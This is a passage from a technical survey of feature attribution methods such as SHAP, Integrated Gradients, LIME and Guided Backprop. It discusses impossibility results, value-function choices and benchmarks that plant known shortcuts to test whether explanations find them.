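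The result for SHAP is more surprising because SHAP evaluates the model over a much larger region. The SHAP scores at x0 depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x0. If the features are continuous, a random sample almost never contains such a point. A deep tree can give each sampled input its own tiny leaf, so it can match any predictions on the sample and still have the required SHAP scores at x0. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so it can do this only for a limited number of inputs. The negative result holds even for additive models, if each feature's term can be a deep tree.

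Some explanations cover a whole region and are informative for trees of any depth. An anchor without exceptions guarantees the label throughout a box, and the nearest counterfactual guarantees that no closer input has a different label. In practice, counterfactual software searches for a nearby input with a different label but cannot prove that it has found the nearest.

Collecting more explanations doesn't help either, since Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results still hold for any finite number of gradients or SHAP explanations. This is consistent with the SHAP plots described earlier, which exposed the peak by comparing scores at neighbouring inputs. Reading a curve off such a plot requires assuming that the model does nothing unusual between the plotted points, and the rich classes include models that violate this assumption. The theorem also covers only what the user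 can exclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could support probable conclusions.

They advise supplying a fact about the model's complexity along with the explanation. This is easy for a tree, since the developer knows its maximum depth. The results cover only tabular data and do not show how shallow a tree must be before its SHAP scores are useful to a loan applicant.

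### Choosing a method means choosing a neighbourhood

Restricting the model class is one way to make scores meaningful. Another is to limit the inputs to which they apply. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all fit a simple model g to f around the input x0:

g* = the g in G that minimises E[ℓ(f, g, x0, ξ)].

Here G is a class of simple models, usually linear ones, ξ is a random change to the input, and the loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f after the change. The distribution of ξ is the neighbourhood. SmoothGrad uses Gaussian noise of a fixed size, and the gradient uses Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1. KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate SHAP values, and the original form of LIME both set random subsets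 of the features to zero. Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM do not fit this framework.

Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let

d(f, G) = min over g in G of the greatest loss of g over all inputs,

which is the error that even the best simple model must make somewhere. However well an explanation g* fits f in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its greatest loss is at least d(f, G). The proof is short. Since g* belongs to G, its greatest loss over all inputs cannot be smaller than the minimum over G. Take the input where g* does worst, and choose any neighbourhood that contains it.

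The first term of the worked example is min(z, 1). On the range from 0 to 2, its best straight-line approximation is 0.25 + 0.5z, which is off by 0.25 at z = 0, 1 and 2, so d is 0.25. The gradient at z = 2 corresponds to a flat line at 1, which fits perfectly from 1 to 2 but is off by 1 at z = 0. Integrated Gradients corresponds to the line 0.5z, which is exact at z = 0 and 2 but off by 0.5 at z = 1.

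The theorem does not restrict where the second neighbourhood is, so it may be far from x0, where nobody expects a tangent to be accurate. The theorem is also trivial when f itself belongs to G, because d is then zero.

An experiment by Han and colleagues is more informative because researchers use both of the neighbourhoods it compares. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country and explained its output at 100 test points. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely affect the output if the ranking is good. When they set these features to zero, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP were among the best methods. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad were best.

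For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend methods that return a linear model's weights, such as the gradient and SmoothGrad. Integrated Gradients and SHAP return each weight multiplied by the input value, but a user can undo the multiplication, so this is a weak reason to reject them. The paper's better advice is to decide which changes to the input matter and use the method that fits the model under those changes.

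### The same Shapley values with a different best order

For SHAP, the relevant changes are combinations of present and absent features, and its scores can mislead even about these. In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge a feature ranking by a form of insertion score, revealing the features in order and adding up the outputs at each step. They prove that two functions can have identical Shapley values even though different orders maximise the score for each.

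For example, let U(S) be the output when only the features in S are present. Suppose feature 1 adds 3 to the output, feature 2 adds 2 and feature 3 adds 1, so their Shapley values are 3, 2 and 1. Now suppose the output is 2 lower when only feature 1 is present and when only features 2 and 3 are present.

| Features present | Original output | Changed output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
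| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 1 |
| all | 6 | 6 |

Feature 1 now contributes 2 less when it comes first and 2 more when it comes last. These cases occur in equally many orders, so its Shapley value is still 3. The other two values don't change. In the original function, the order 1, 2, 3 gives the best total, 3 + 5 + 6 = 14. After the change, that order gives 12, while 2, 1, 3 gives 13.

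The theorem requires at least three features because, with two, the difference between the Shapley values is U({1}) − U({2}), so the Shapley order is always the best one. The theorem also allows changes to U of any size. In the example, the best order changes only if the reduction exceeds 1, the gap between the scores of features 1 and 2. The theorem divides the possible orders into at least two groups, and a suitable change to U can move the best order into any chosen group, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular order can be made the best. It also doesn't establish how often trained models behave like this.

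Li and colleagues blame linearity and propose methods without it. They also give two four-feature functions, found by random search, for which the Shapley order is the best possible. For the sum of the two functions, the Shapley order is the worst possible. This happens because Shapley values rank the features by an additive approximation of U, which discards the interactions that determine the best order. Someone who cares about this insertion score and has only three features can try all six orders.

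### Correlated features and retrained models

*The Attribution Impossibility* concerns many models instead of one. It starts with each feature's importance in each trained model, such as the feature's average absolute SHAP value over a dataset. A ranking of features is faithful to a model if it puts x1 above x2 whenever x1 is more important in that model. It is stable if it is the same for every model the training procedure could produce, and complete if it has no ties.

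The proof outlined earlier assumes that there are two trained models that rank a pair of correlated features in opposite orders. The paper calls this assumption the Rashomon property, and the proof assistant Lean has verified the argument, taking the property as given.

Correlation alone does not guarantee that property. The paper derives it for interchangeable features, where swapping x1 and x2 leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the swapped version of any model fits equally well and has the opposite ranking. The paper also states that the property is inevitable whenever features are correlated and the training algorithm treats them alike, but that proof also requires the features to be interchangeable in the data. Suppose the label is x1 plus noise, and x2 is a noisy copy of x1 with a correlation of 0.9. Given enough data, linear regression always puts nearly all the weight on x1.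 All the fitted models then rank x1 above x2, so one ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

The paper nevertheless found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Its remedy is to average the absolute SHAP values over independently trained models, ideally 25 or more, and accept ties between interchangeable features. The average describes which features models trained this way tend to rely on. But an auditor of a particular deployed model needs a ranking faithful to that model, even if retraining would change the ranking.

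### Intervening on the other features or conditioning on them

Correlation also forces a choice when there is only one model. SHAP needs the output when only some features are known, and there are two ways to define it. If S is the set of known features,

intervening: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditioning: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Intervening fills in the unknown features from the data while ignoring the known ones, so it can create implausible combinations. Conditioning fills them in with values that are likely given the known ones. The earlier examples all used intervening, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved their theorem for that version. They expect a similar result for conditioning but did not prove one.

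The model f(x1, x2) = x1 ignores x2. Suppose both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the input is (1, 2).

| Known features | Expected output, intervening | Expected output, conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Intervening gives scores of (1, 0). Conditioning on x2 = 2 raises the expected value of x1 to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The score for x1 is then the average of 1 − 0 and 1 − 1.6, which is 0.2, and the score for x2 is the average of 1.6 − 0 and 1 − 1, which is 0.8. Both pairs of scores add up to 1, but conditioning gives the higher score to x2, which the model never uses.

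Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that whether to use conditioning depends on the purpose of the attribution. They trained a linear model of mortality without body mass index, and conditioning still gave that feature credit because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. That credit would be a mistake in an account of how the model computes its output, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model uses other features as a stand-in for a sensitive one the developers removed.

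Their two main experiments favour different value functions. In the first, they took a logistic regression model of loan defaults and set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, in order of Shapley value. The order from intervening lowered the predicted risk much more than the order from conditioning. This was almost bound to happen, since for a linear model the intervening score βi(xi − μi) is exactly the change from setting feature i to its average μi. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep only one gene from a correlated group. Conditioning spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than intervening did. Intervening also did better with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, than with the Lasso, so changing the model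 can serve the same purpose as changing the value function.

Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over whether to intervene or condition. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend intervening for almost all uses. Aas, Jullum and Løland favour conditioning for risk management because intervening evaluates the model on inputs that never occur. Many users never make this choice themselves. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, intervene by default.

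Günther and colleagues give an extreme case of the problem with intervening, in which all the data lie on the diagonal x1 = x2, so the functions x1 and x2 make identical predictions on the data. At (1, 1), with both features averaging 0, intervening gives (1, 0) for one function and (0, 1) for the other, while conditioning gives (0.5, 0.5) for both. The intervening scores correctly describe what each function computes off the diagonal, but that behavior matters only if someone could change one feature without the other.

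Conditioning doesn't show what causes the outcome in the world. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that two variables can become associated merely because we condition on a third, so an unimportant feature may appear important. It proposes using knowledge of the causal relationships between the features, which the data alone do not supply.

### Asking the model directly

A user who can run the model on new inputs can avoid many of these choices. Bilodeau and colleagues give a test for spurious features that relies on repeated queries. As in their formal definition, the output just above the input is either zero throughout a range of width δ or reaches at least ε somewhere in it. The auditor draws n values of the feature at random from this range, runs the model at each, and concludes that the feature matters if any output is positive. The test never gives a false alarm. If the output can change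 by at most L per unit of the feature, its sensitivity is, according to the paper,

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

The formula comes from the width of the peak. If the output reaches ε at some point, it must be positive at every point closer than ε/L. This gives an interval of width 2ε/L, which a random query hits with probability 2ε/(Lδ). For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, that probability is 0.4, so five queries miss with probability 0.6⁵ and the sensitivity is about 92%. (The main text of the paper compares the outputs with ε, but the proof in the appendix compares them with zero, as here.)

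The proof does not account for peaks at the edge of the range. The function max(0, x − 0.04) reaches 0.01 at x = 0.05 but is positive on only the last fifth of the range, so five queries detect it 67% of the time. Replacing 2ε with ε makes the formula safe, and the auditor then needs 11 queries for a detection probability above 90%.

With ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a random query must land close to the peak in all ten at once. The paper estimates that 90% sensitivity requires roughly 20,000 queries, but its formula gives 88% for that number and reaches 90% at about 22,000. If the peak is in a corner of the range, 90% sensitivity requires about 22 million queries.

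Evenly spaced queries work much better than random ones. If an auditor divides the range into three equal parts and queries the midpoint of each, any peak is within 0.0084 of a query, and the output at that query must be at least 0.0016. Three queries therefore detect every such model. The same grid for ten features takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the worst-case number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. An auditor can often avoid this by asking a narrower question, such as whether brightening all ten pixels by the same amount affects the output, which again takes three queries.

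The guarantee depends on knowing L. If L were 100 instead of 1, a single feature would need about 250 evenly spaced queries. A limit on the slope is enough for this test, but it does not make gradients informative. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem about SHAP and Integrated Gradients still holds under such a limit.

People affected by a decision usually can't query the model, but the organisation that runs it can query it for them. In *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026) consider customers who change their features to lower an insurance premium. Suppose a simplified model predicts that fitting a tracking device will save a customer 100, but the device really saves 40 and costs 60. A customer who fits it because of the prediction loses 20. Vo and colleagues prove that a simplified model can protect every customer from such a loss, whatever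 their costs, only if it never overstates the saving from a change that really lowers the premium. LIME and SHAP do not guarantee that this condition holds.

Under one proposal, the insurer recommends a specific change and states the premium that the real model would charge after it. A customer who sees a saving of 40 for a device that costs 60 will decline. This protection assumes that customers either follow the recommendation or change nothing, because the insurer reports the model's output only for that change.

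## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Researchers can answer some questions about a model by querying it directly, then check whether the attribution scores lead to the same answer. Alternatively, they can build the data so that a model succeeds only by using a particular feature, and check whether that feature gets a high score.

Human judgement about which words matter is not a substitute for a known right answer, because a model may rely on different words. Ju and colleagues trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about short texts, with 65.7% accuracy. When they replaced the questions with blanks, the model kept its original answer 64.0% of the time. A person asked to mark the important words would probably mark some in the question, but an attribution that gave those words high scores could often be wrong about this model.

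### Querying the model near the input

Bilodeau and colleagues tested their theorem on networks trained on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in E. coli, and abalone age) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing, and the small photographs of CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained ten networks that differed only in random seed, and computed attributions for 20 test examples.

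To find the right answer for one feature, they made 20 copies of the input and changed only that feature, in even steps from 10% of its range below its actual value to 10% above. For recourse, they compared the average output over the upper half of the copies with the average over the lower half. For the search for spurious features, they computed the variance of the 20 outputs and counted the model as sensitive to the feature if this variance exceeded the 80th percentile of the variances from 100 other examples. Because this threshold is relative, a model counted as not sensitive may still use the feature.

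The researchers then predicted these answers from the scores. In the recourse task, they predicted "raise" when the score was above a threshold, and in the sensitivity task, they compared the score's absolute value with a threshold. They plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate at 40 thresholds to produce an ROC curve. Better methods have curves further above the diagonal line that random guessing would produce.

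SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were much better than chance on some tabular tasks but no better than chance on others, and all the methods were near chance on images. The ranking of methods therefore varied across datasets. Results were similar for neighbourhoods from 1% to 50% of a feature's range. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the local methods did better on tabular data because networks trained on it can be quite simple, so the slope at one point is a better guide to the surrounding region.

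These results agree with the theorem, but SHAP would do poorly on the recourse test even for a linear model, where the theorem does not apply. Take f(z) = 2z with data that average 0. SHAP gives a score of 2 at z = 1 and −2 at z = −1, although raising z raises the output at both points. If scores above a threshold of 0 are taken to predict that raising z raises the output, the prediction is right at z = 1 and wrong at z = −1. Dividing each score by z minus its average would correct this, but the experiment used the raw scores.

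Integrated Gradients has the same problem when its baseline is the average. It generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum. The linear example suggests that this is because an input is almost never below the minimum, so a linear model's score has the same sign as the slope. Some of the poor recourse results may therefore come from how the researchers turned scores into predictions. The sensitivity results are stronger evidence that the theorem matters in practice, because they don't depend on the score's sign.

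The image results are puzzling because the gradient should predict the effect of a small change to one pixel. But changing one pixel hardly affects a confident classifier's output, and Bilodeau and colleagues report that with very small neighbourhoods the computed output did not change at all. Some of the right answers for images may therefore be rounding error, which no method could predict.

### Planting words in a text

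A developer often does not know which feature to query and wants to find it from the scores. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested whether this works by inserting artificial words into texts and making the label depend on them. But a model can ignore a planted word, or use it together with others, even if the word predicts the label perfectly. A method that gives the planted word a low score would then be right.

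They used short film-review sentences (SST2), full film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not (Toxicity). To each training set they added copies of existing texts with the artificial words inserted, which made it 20% larger. There were three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: one artificial word marks each class.
- Token in context: the class word determines the label only if a second artificial word is also present.
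- Ordered pair: the order of two artificial words determines the label.

For two-word shortcuts, they also put one of the words into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model could not rely on one word alone.

Two checks address the objection. On new texts that all contained the shortcut, the models trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data were 50% accurate on them, so the ordinary words did not help predict the new labels. Bastings and colleagues also tried test texts in which the shortcut contradicted the original label, and found very similar results.

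They measured precision, the share of the k top-ranked words that were planted, where k is the number of planted words (one or two). They tested BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large body of text, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. The table gives each method's highest precision across all the settings they tried. "Gradient" here means the length of the gradient vector, because a word enters the network as a list of numbers and has a derivative for each number.

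| Model and data | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, SST2 | all but gradient, 1.00 | Integrated Gradients, 0.88 | gradient × input, 0.92 |
| LSTM, IMDB | all four methods, 1.00 | LIME, 0.73 | Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, 0.81 |
| LSTM, Toxicity | all but gradient, 1.00 | LIME, 0.96 | Integrated Gradients, 0.95 |
| BERT, SST2 | gradient, 0.99 | gradient, 0.99 | gradient, 1.00 |
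| BERT, IMDB | LIME, 1.00 | gradient, 0.87 | gradient, 0.96 |
| BERT, Toxicity | LIME, 1.00 | gradient, 0.99 | gradient, 1.00 |

The method ranking was fairly stable for BERT, with the gradient first or within 0.01 of first in all nine cases. It was less stable for the LSTM, where the gradient's precision on the two-word shortcuts was only 0.50 to 0.56, about what it would be if the gradient always ranked just one of the two words at the top. Gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the numbers representing the word, had perfect precision on the LSTM's single-token shortcuts but only 0.29 to 0.59 on BERT's. Its precision on the LSTM also fell to 0.35 for the token in context on IMDB.

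Settings within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient vector instead of taking its length reduced precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. On BERT's single-token shortcut in SST2, Integrated Gradients had a precision of 0.29 with zeros as the baseline and 0.71 with BERT's mask token.

Bastings and colleagues also recorded how far down the ranking a reader must go to find every planted word, and this measure can change which method does best. For the LSTM on IMDB in the token-in-context setting, LIME had the best precision, 0.73 against 0.50 for the gradient. But finding both planted words took an average of 76 words in LIME's ranking and only 22 in the gradient's. All these figures come from a single run with one trained model per setting, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

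The two checks show that the planted words determine the predicted class, but the other words may still affect the output. Suppose the logit is 10s + b, where s is +1 or −1 depending on the shortcut and b is between −1 and 1 depending on the rest of the review. The sign of the logit always agrees with s, so accuracy is perfect, but the output still depends on b. An attribution should therefore give the other words some credit. This need not lower precision, which requires only that the planted words come first.

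### Removing the other signals

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) made the original features of images useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species and kept each label with probability r, flipping it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the original features has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% when r = 0.5. They then altered every image whose new label was positive, for instance by adding a watermark, blurring the edges or shifting the colours in a stripe. On 200 test images, the probability of reaching 95% accuracy without using the alteration is below 10⁻⁴³. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 exceeded 95%.

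A network can also use the absence of a signal. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, the network can recognise a negative image by the lack of a watermark at the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted attribution as correct if it fell anywhere an alteration might have appeared.

Nearly all of the attribution should fall inside this region, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% inside the region when it covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from random scores. SHAP's success depended heavily on the type of alteration, and the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. The share of attribution inside the region should also rise during training, as the network comes to rely on the alteration, but this rise was clear only for SHAP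 with watermarks.

SHAP was thus the best method in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues but close to chance in those of Bilodeau and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues asked where the useful information was, while Bilodeau and colleagues asked how the output responds to a small change.

The share of attribution is also a much stricter measure than precision. Suppose a watermark covers 5% of an image and each of its pixels scores ten times as high as every pixel elsewhere. The top-ranked pixels are then all in the watermark, but the watermark receives only 34% of the total attribution. The correct share may also be somewhat below 100%, because a network with perfect accuracy may still respond to the bird, as in the formula 10s + b.

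Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment on randomly labeled beer reviews. They changed every article to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, and a network learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy. They examined its attention weights, which determine how much each word counts when the network combines the words into one representation. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than if every word had been weighted equally.

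They also tested rationale models, which select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. These models selected the articles almost perfectly. But when the articles in only one half of each review depended on the label, some models also selected uninformative articles from the other half. By design, a rationale model's prediction depends only on the selected words, but a user cannot tell which of them affected it.

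### Comparing two models or two images

An earlier benchmark relied only on knowing the relative importance of a feature to two networks. For *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every object appeared in every scene equally often. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same 100,000 images. The object should matter more to the first network than to the second.

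They checked this by removing parts of the images. Without the objects, the object classifier's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is chance level, while the scene classifier's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. When a grey background replaced the scenery, the scene classifier's accuracy fell to 9.8% and the object classifier's rose to 93.1%.

Yang and Kim then compared attribution methods in three ways.

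| Comparison | Expected result | Best methods |
|---|---|---|
| one image, two classifiers | the object scores higher for the object classifier | TCAV, then Grad-CAM |
| scene classifier, image with and without the object | the object scores lower than the scenery it covers | Grad-CAM and gradient |
| one classifier, image with and without a dog adjusted to leave the output almost unchanged | the score of that region changes by less than 10% | Grad-CAM and gradient |

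TCAV scores a whole concept, such as "dog", instead of individual pixels, so only the first comparison applies to it. The ranking of the methods depended on the comparison. Grad-CAM was at or near the top each time, but the gradient did well on the second and third comparisons and poorly on the first, where SmoothGrad did better. In the third, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient gave the dog's region a much higher score in over 80% of the images, although the dog barely affected the output.

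Zhou and colleagues criticize the removal checks. A photograph with a grey background is unlike anything in the training data, so a network that does not normally depend on the scenery may still fail on it. Cutting out an object also leaves its outline, which can reveal what the object was. The drop from 91.1% to 9.7% is still strong evidence that the object classifier needs the objects, but the checks do not establish how much each network uses the rest of the image.

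Yang and Kim also trained ten scene classifiers, with dogs in the images of one scene class, then two, and so on up to all ten. A dog should matter less to a classifier the more classes it appears in. Removing the dog from images of bamboo forests reduced accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in one to six classes, and by at most 2 points when they appeared in seven or more. By this measure, the dog's importance dropped suddenly. Without the removal check, a researcher might have expected a gradual decline and scored an accurate attribution method poorly.

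### Setting the weights by hand

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show that the answer designed into a dataset can differ from what the network uses. They built images in which the objects in the centre and at the edge were both relevant to the label, and trained a network to 100% accuracy. The network used only the objects at the edge. The benchmark would therefore have penalised an attribution method for correctly giving the central object no credit.

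Their solution was to stop training networks and set the weights themselves. Their main network names the most common colour among the coloured patches in an image. Let I_R(r) be 1 if a pixel's red value r is exactly R and 0 otherwise, with similar detectors for green and blue. The colour detector is

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2),

which is 1 if all three values match and 0 if any of them does not. Later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel of a target colour therefore adds the same amount to the score for its colour, and the researchers know this from the weights.

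They compared each attribution with this answer using an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of relevant pixels recovered, and required at least 0.5. Small choices determined whether a method passed:

- Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline, (0, 0, 0), and passed with the background colour, (20, 20, 20).
- LIME scores groups of neighbouring pixels. It passed or failed depending on the program that divided the image into groups.
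- DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, passed when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores. It failed when it had to separate pixels that raise the output from pixels that lower it.

Part of the improvement in Integrated Gradients follows directly from the choice of baseline. When the baseline is the background colour, every background pixel equals the baseline and so scores zero regardless of the network. The designed answer also counts a pixel as relevant if replacing it with background changes the output, so the test measures the effect of removing a pixel. A method that correctly described the effect of making a pixel slightly redder could therefore fail.

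Zhang and colleagues ranked the methods against this known answer and compared that ranking with one from an insertion test, which reveals pixels in order of their scores. The rank correlation was 0.42. It fell to 0.02 when they made the network respond unpredictably to colours it was not designed to handle, to imitate a trained network given unfamiliar inputs.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to a collection of small tests, most of which pair synthetic data with a hand-built network that has one known behaviour. In one test, a feature with a value of 0 is important, as a heart rate of zero would be in a medical model. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros necessarily gives such a feature a score of 0. In another test, some features add the same amount to the logit of every class, so they do not affect the probabilities. Their correct score is zero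 if f is a probability, but not if f is a logit. Lee and colleagues also found that a popular software library did not implement one of its attribution methods as expected, an error that a hand-built network can reveal more clearly than a trained one.

When researchers set a network's weights by hand, they know what the network uses, but it may not resemble a trained one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend their tests for ruling methods out, since a method that passes may still fail on other networks.

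### Answers that describe the data instead of the model

Many recent benchmarks still train a network and take the right answer from the data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates tables with 20 features, most of them noise. For its linear dataset, the right answer is each feature's weight in the generating formula times its distance from the mean. For the other datasets, it is the slope of the true function times the input. The trained networks classified about 840 to 921 of 1,000 test rows correctly, and the benchmark uses only those rows. But a network can predict the correct class without having the same slopes as the formula. Defining the answer as slope times input also favours methods that compute something similar, including the input-times-gradient method the paper proposes.

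Attribution scores can show where a network differs from the designed function it was trained to learn. *Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings* (2025) trained a network to judge whether a proposed solution to an optimisation problem satisfies all the constraints. The paper notes that the gradient should in theory be zero, because the answer jumps from no to yes. The network learned a continuous slope instead, so many of its gradients were not zero. Those gradients are correct for the network but would count as errors if judged against the designed function.

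Even a perfect model can depend on a feature that has no association with the label. Suppose x1 is a signal plus noise, x2 is the same noise alone, and the label is the signal. The model f = x1 − x2 recovers the label exactly, although x2 alone is no help in predicting it. A feature like x2 is called a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization*, published in 2026, reports that the gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give suppressors non-zero scores, and treats this as attributing importance to variables unrelated to the target. That is a serious error for someone who wants to know which variables are associated with a disease, but the scores are right for someone debugging this model, because the model fails without x2.

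*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) reduces the risk of a wrong reference answer by placing simple shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds do not predict the class, so attribution to them counts as an error. The paper says one can "reasonably assume" that the network uses the shape, but it would be less safe to assume that the network uses the whole shape, since a few corners may be enough to tell a square from a circle.

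Networks trained on the same data may also use different features. *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study of heart recordings, compared attributions for networks that differed only in their random seed. The networks all performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of 0.52. The paper suggests that the networks learned different internal representations. Errors in the attribution methods could also cause this disagreement, and researchers cannot separate the two causes without knowing which features each network uses.

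Two recent designs check what each trained model relies on. *Hide and Seek* (2026) marks between 0% and 100% of the training images, in steps of 10%, with a coloured block that reveals the class, and trains a classifier at each step. It then measures how much accuracy drops when the block is missing. As this drop grows, attributions to the real content of the images should shrink. The design measures reliance on the block instead of assuming it, but it tests only the trend across classifiers and does not show whether the attribution for any one image is right.

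*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) checks attributions on individual inputs. It plants shortcuts in data that combine images with text, and keeps only the test inputs where the prediction follows the shortcut even though the other evidence points to a different class. For those inputs, the shortcut must have outweighed everything else. The other evidence may still have lowered the output, so an attribution that gives it a negative score could be correct.

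## Finding a spurious signal that nobody has named

In the experiments above, the researchers had planted the signal and knew where the attribution should fall. A developer who receives a finished model lacks this knowledge. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who has to approve a model that detects arthritis in knee radiographs, without knowing that the model relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image. They conclude that attributions can confirm a visible signal that the engineer already suspects, but do not reliably reveal an unsuspected one.

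### Models with a known defect

Adebayo and colleagues used hand radiographs in five age groups, knee radiographs in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a background blur to the training images of only one class. For example, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the hand radiographs in the pre-puberty group.

To check that a network relied on the planted signal, they added the signal to images that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the marked class. The spurious score is the share of these images that the network then assigns to the marked class. They called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. For example, if a network has a score of 0.9 for the tag, adding those three letters to 100 hand images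 it had not assigned to the pre-puberty group would move 90 of them into that group.

Anyone who suspects that the tag is a spurious signal can compute this score by pasting the tag into a few images. Attributions would therefore be most useful when nobody has thought of the signal, but they performed worst in that case.

### Three measures and a reversal

The study compares heat maps of attribution scores in three ways:

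- Known-signal detection compares a spurious model's map for an image containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern compares a spurious model's map with a normal model's map for an image without the signal. A high value is bad, because a user who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
- False alarm makes the same comparison between the two models for an image that contains the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal model then appears to rely on the signal too.

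All three use the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. Adebayo and colleagues read values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand radiographs with the tag:

| Measure | Better if | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | high | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
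| Cause for concern | low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

For the tag on both knees and dogs, Guided Backprop is the best of the four methods at marking a known tag and the worst on the other two measures. For knees, it scored 0.76 on known-signal detection, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for the other methods, but its cause for concern was 0.66, compared with 0.32 to 0.35. The standard errors are at most 0.035, so chance does not explain these gaps. A benchmark that reported only known-signal detection would rank Guided Backprop first, even though its maps are the least likely to show that an untagged image came from a defective model.

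### Why one property produces all three results

A method that ignored the model and drew the edges in the image would produce identical maps for a spurious model and a normal one, so its cause-for-concern and false-alarm scores would both be 1. It could still do well on known-signal detection, because the edge drawing would also mark a hospital tag, which has sharp letters on a plain background.

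Guided Backprop behaves somewhat like this. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the Guided Backprop maps hardly did, even though the network could no longer classify anything. The Guided Backprop maps also looked much like the output of an ordinary edge detector.

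The cause is the extra step in which Guided Backprop discards negative signals. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, write one step of the backward pass as

r_l = W_lᵀ · max(0, M_l · r_{l+1}),

where r_{l+1} is the signal arriving from the layer above, M_l sets it to zero at units that were off, and W_l holds the layer's weights. The plain gradient has the same formula without the max. The positive and negative parts of the signal can then cancel, and where they cancel depends on which class the analyst has picked. Guided Backprop removes the negative parts at every layer, so much of this information never reaches the pixels. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) proves for a random three-layer network, and then for more realistic ones, that Guided Backprop essentially recovers part of the input image.

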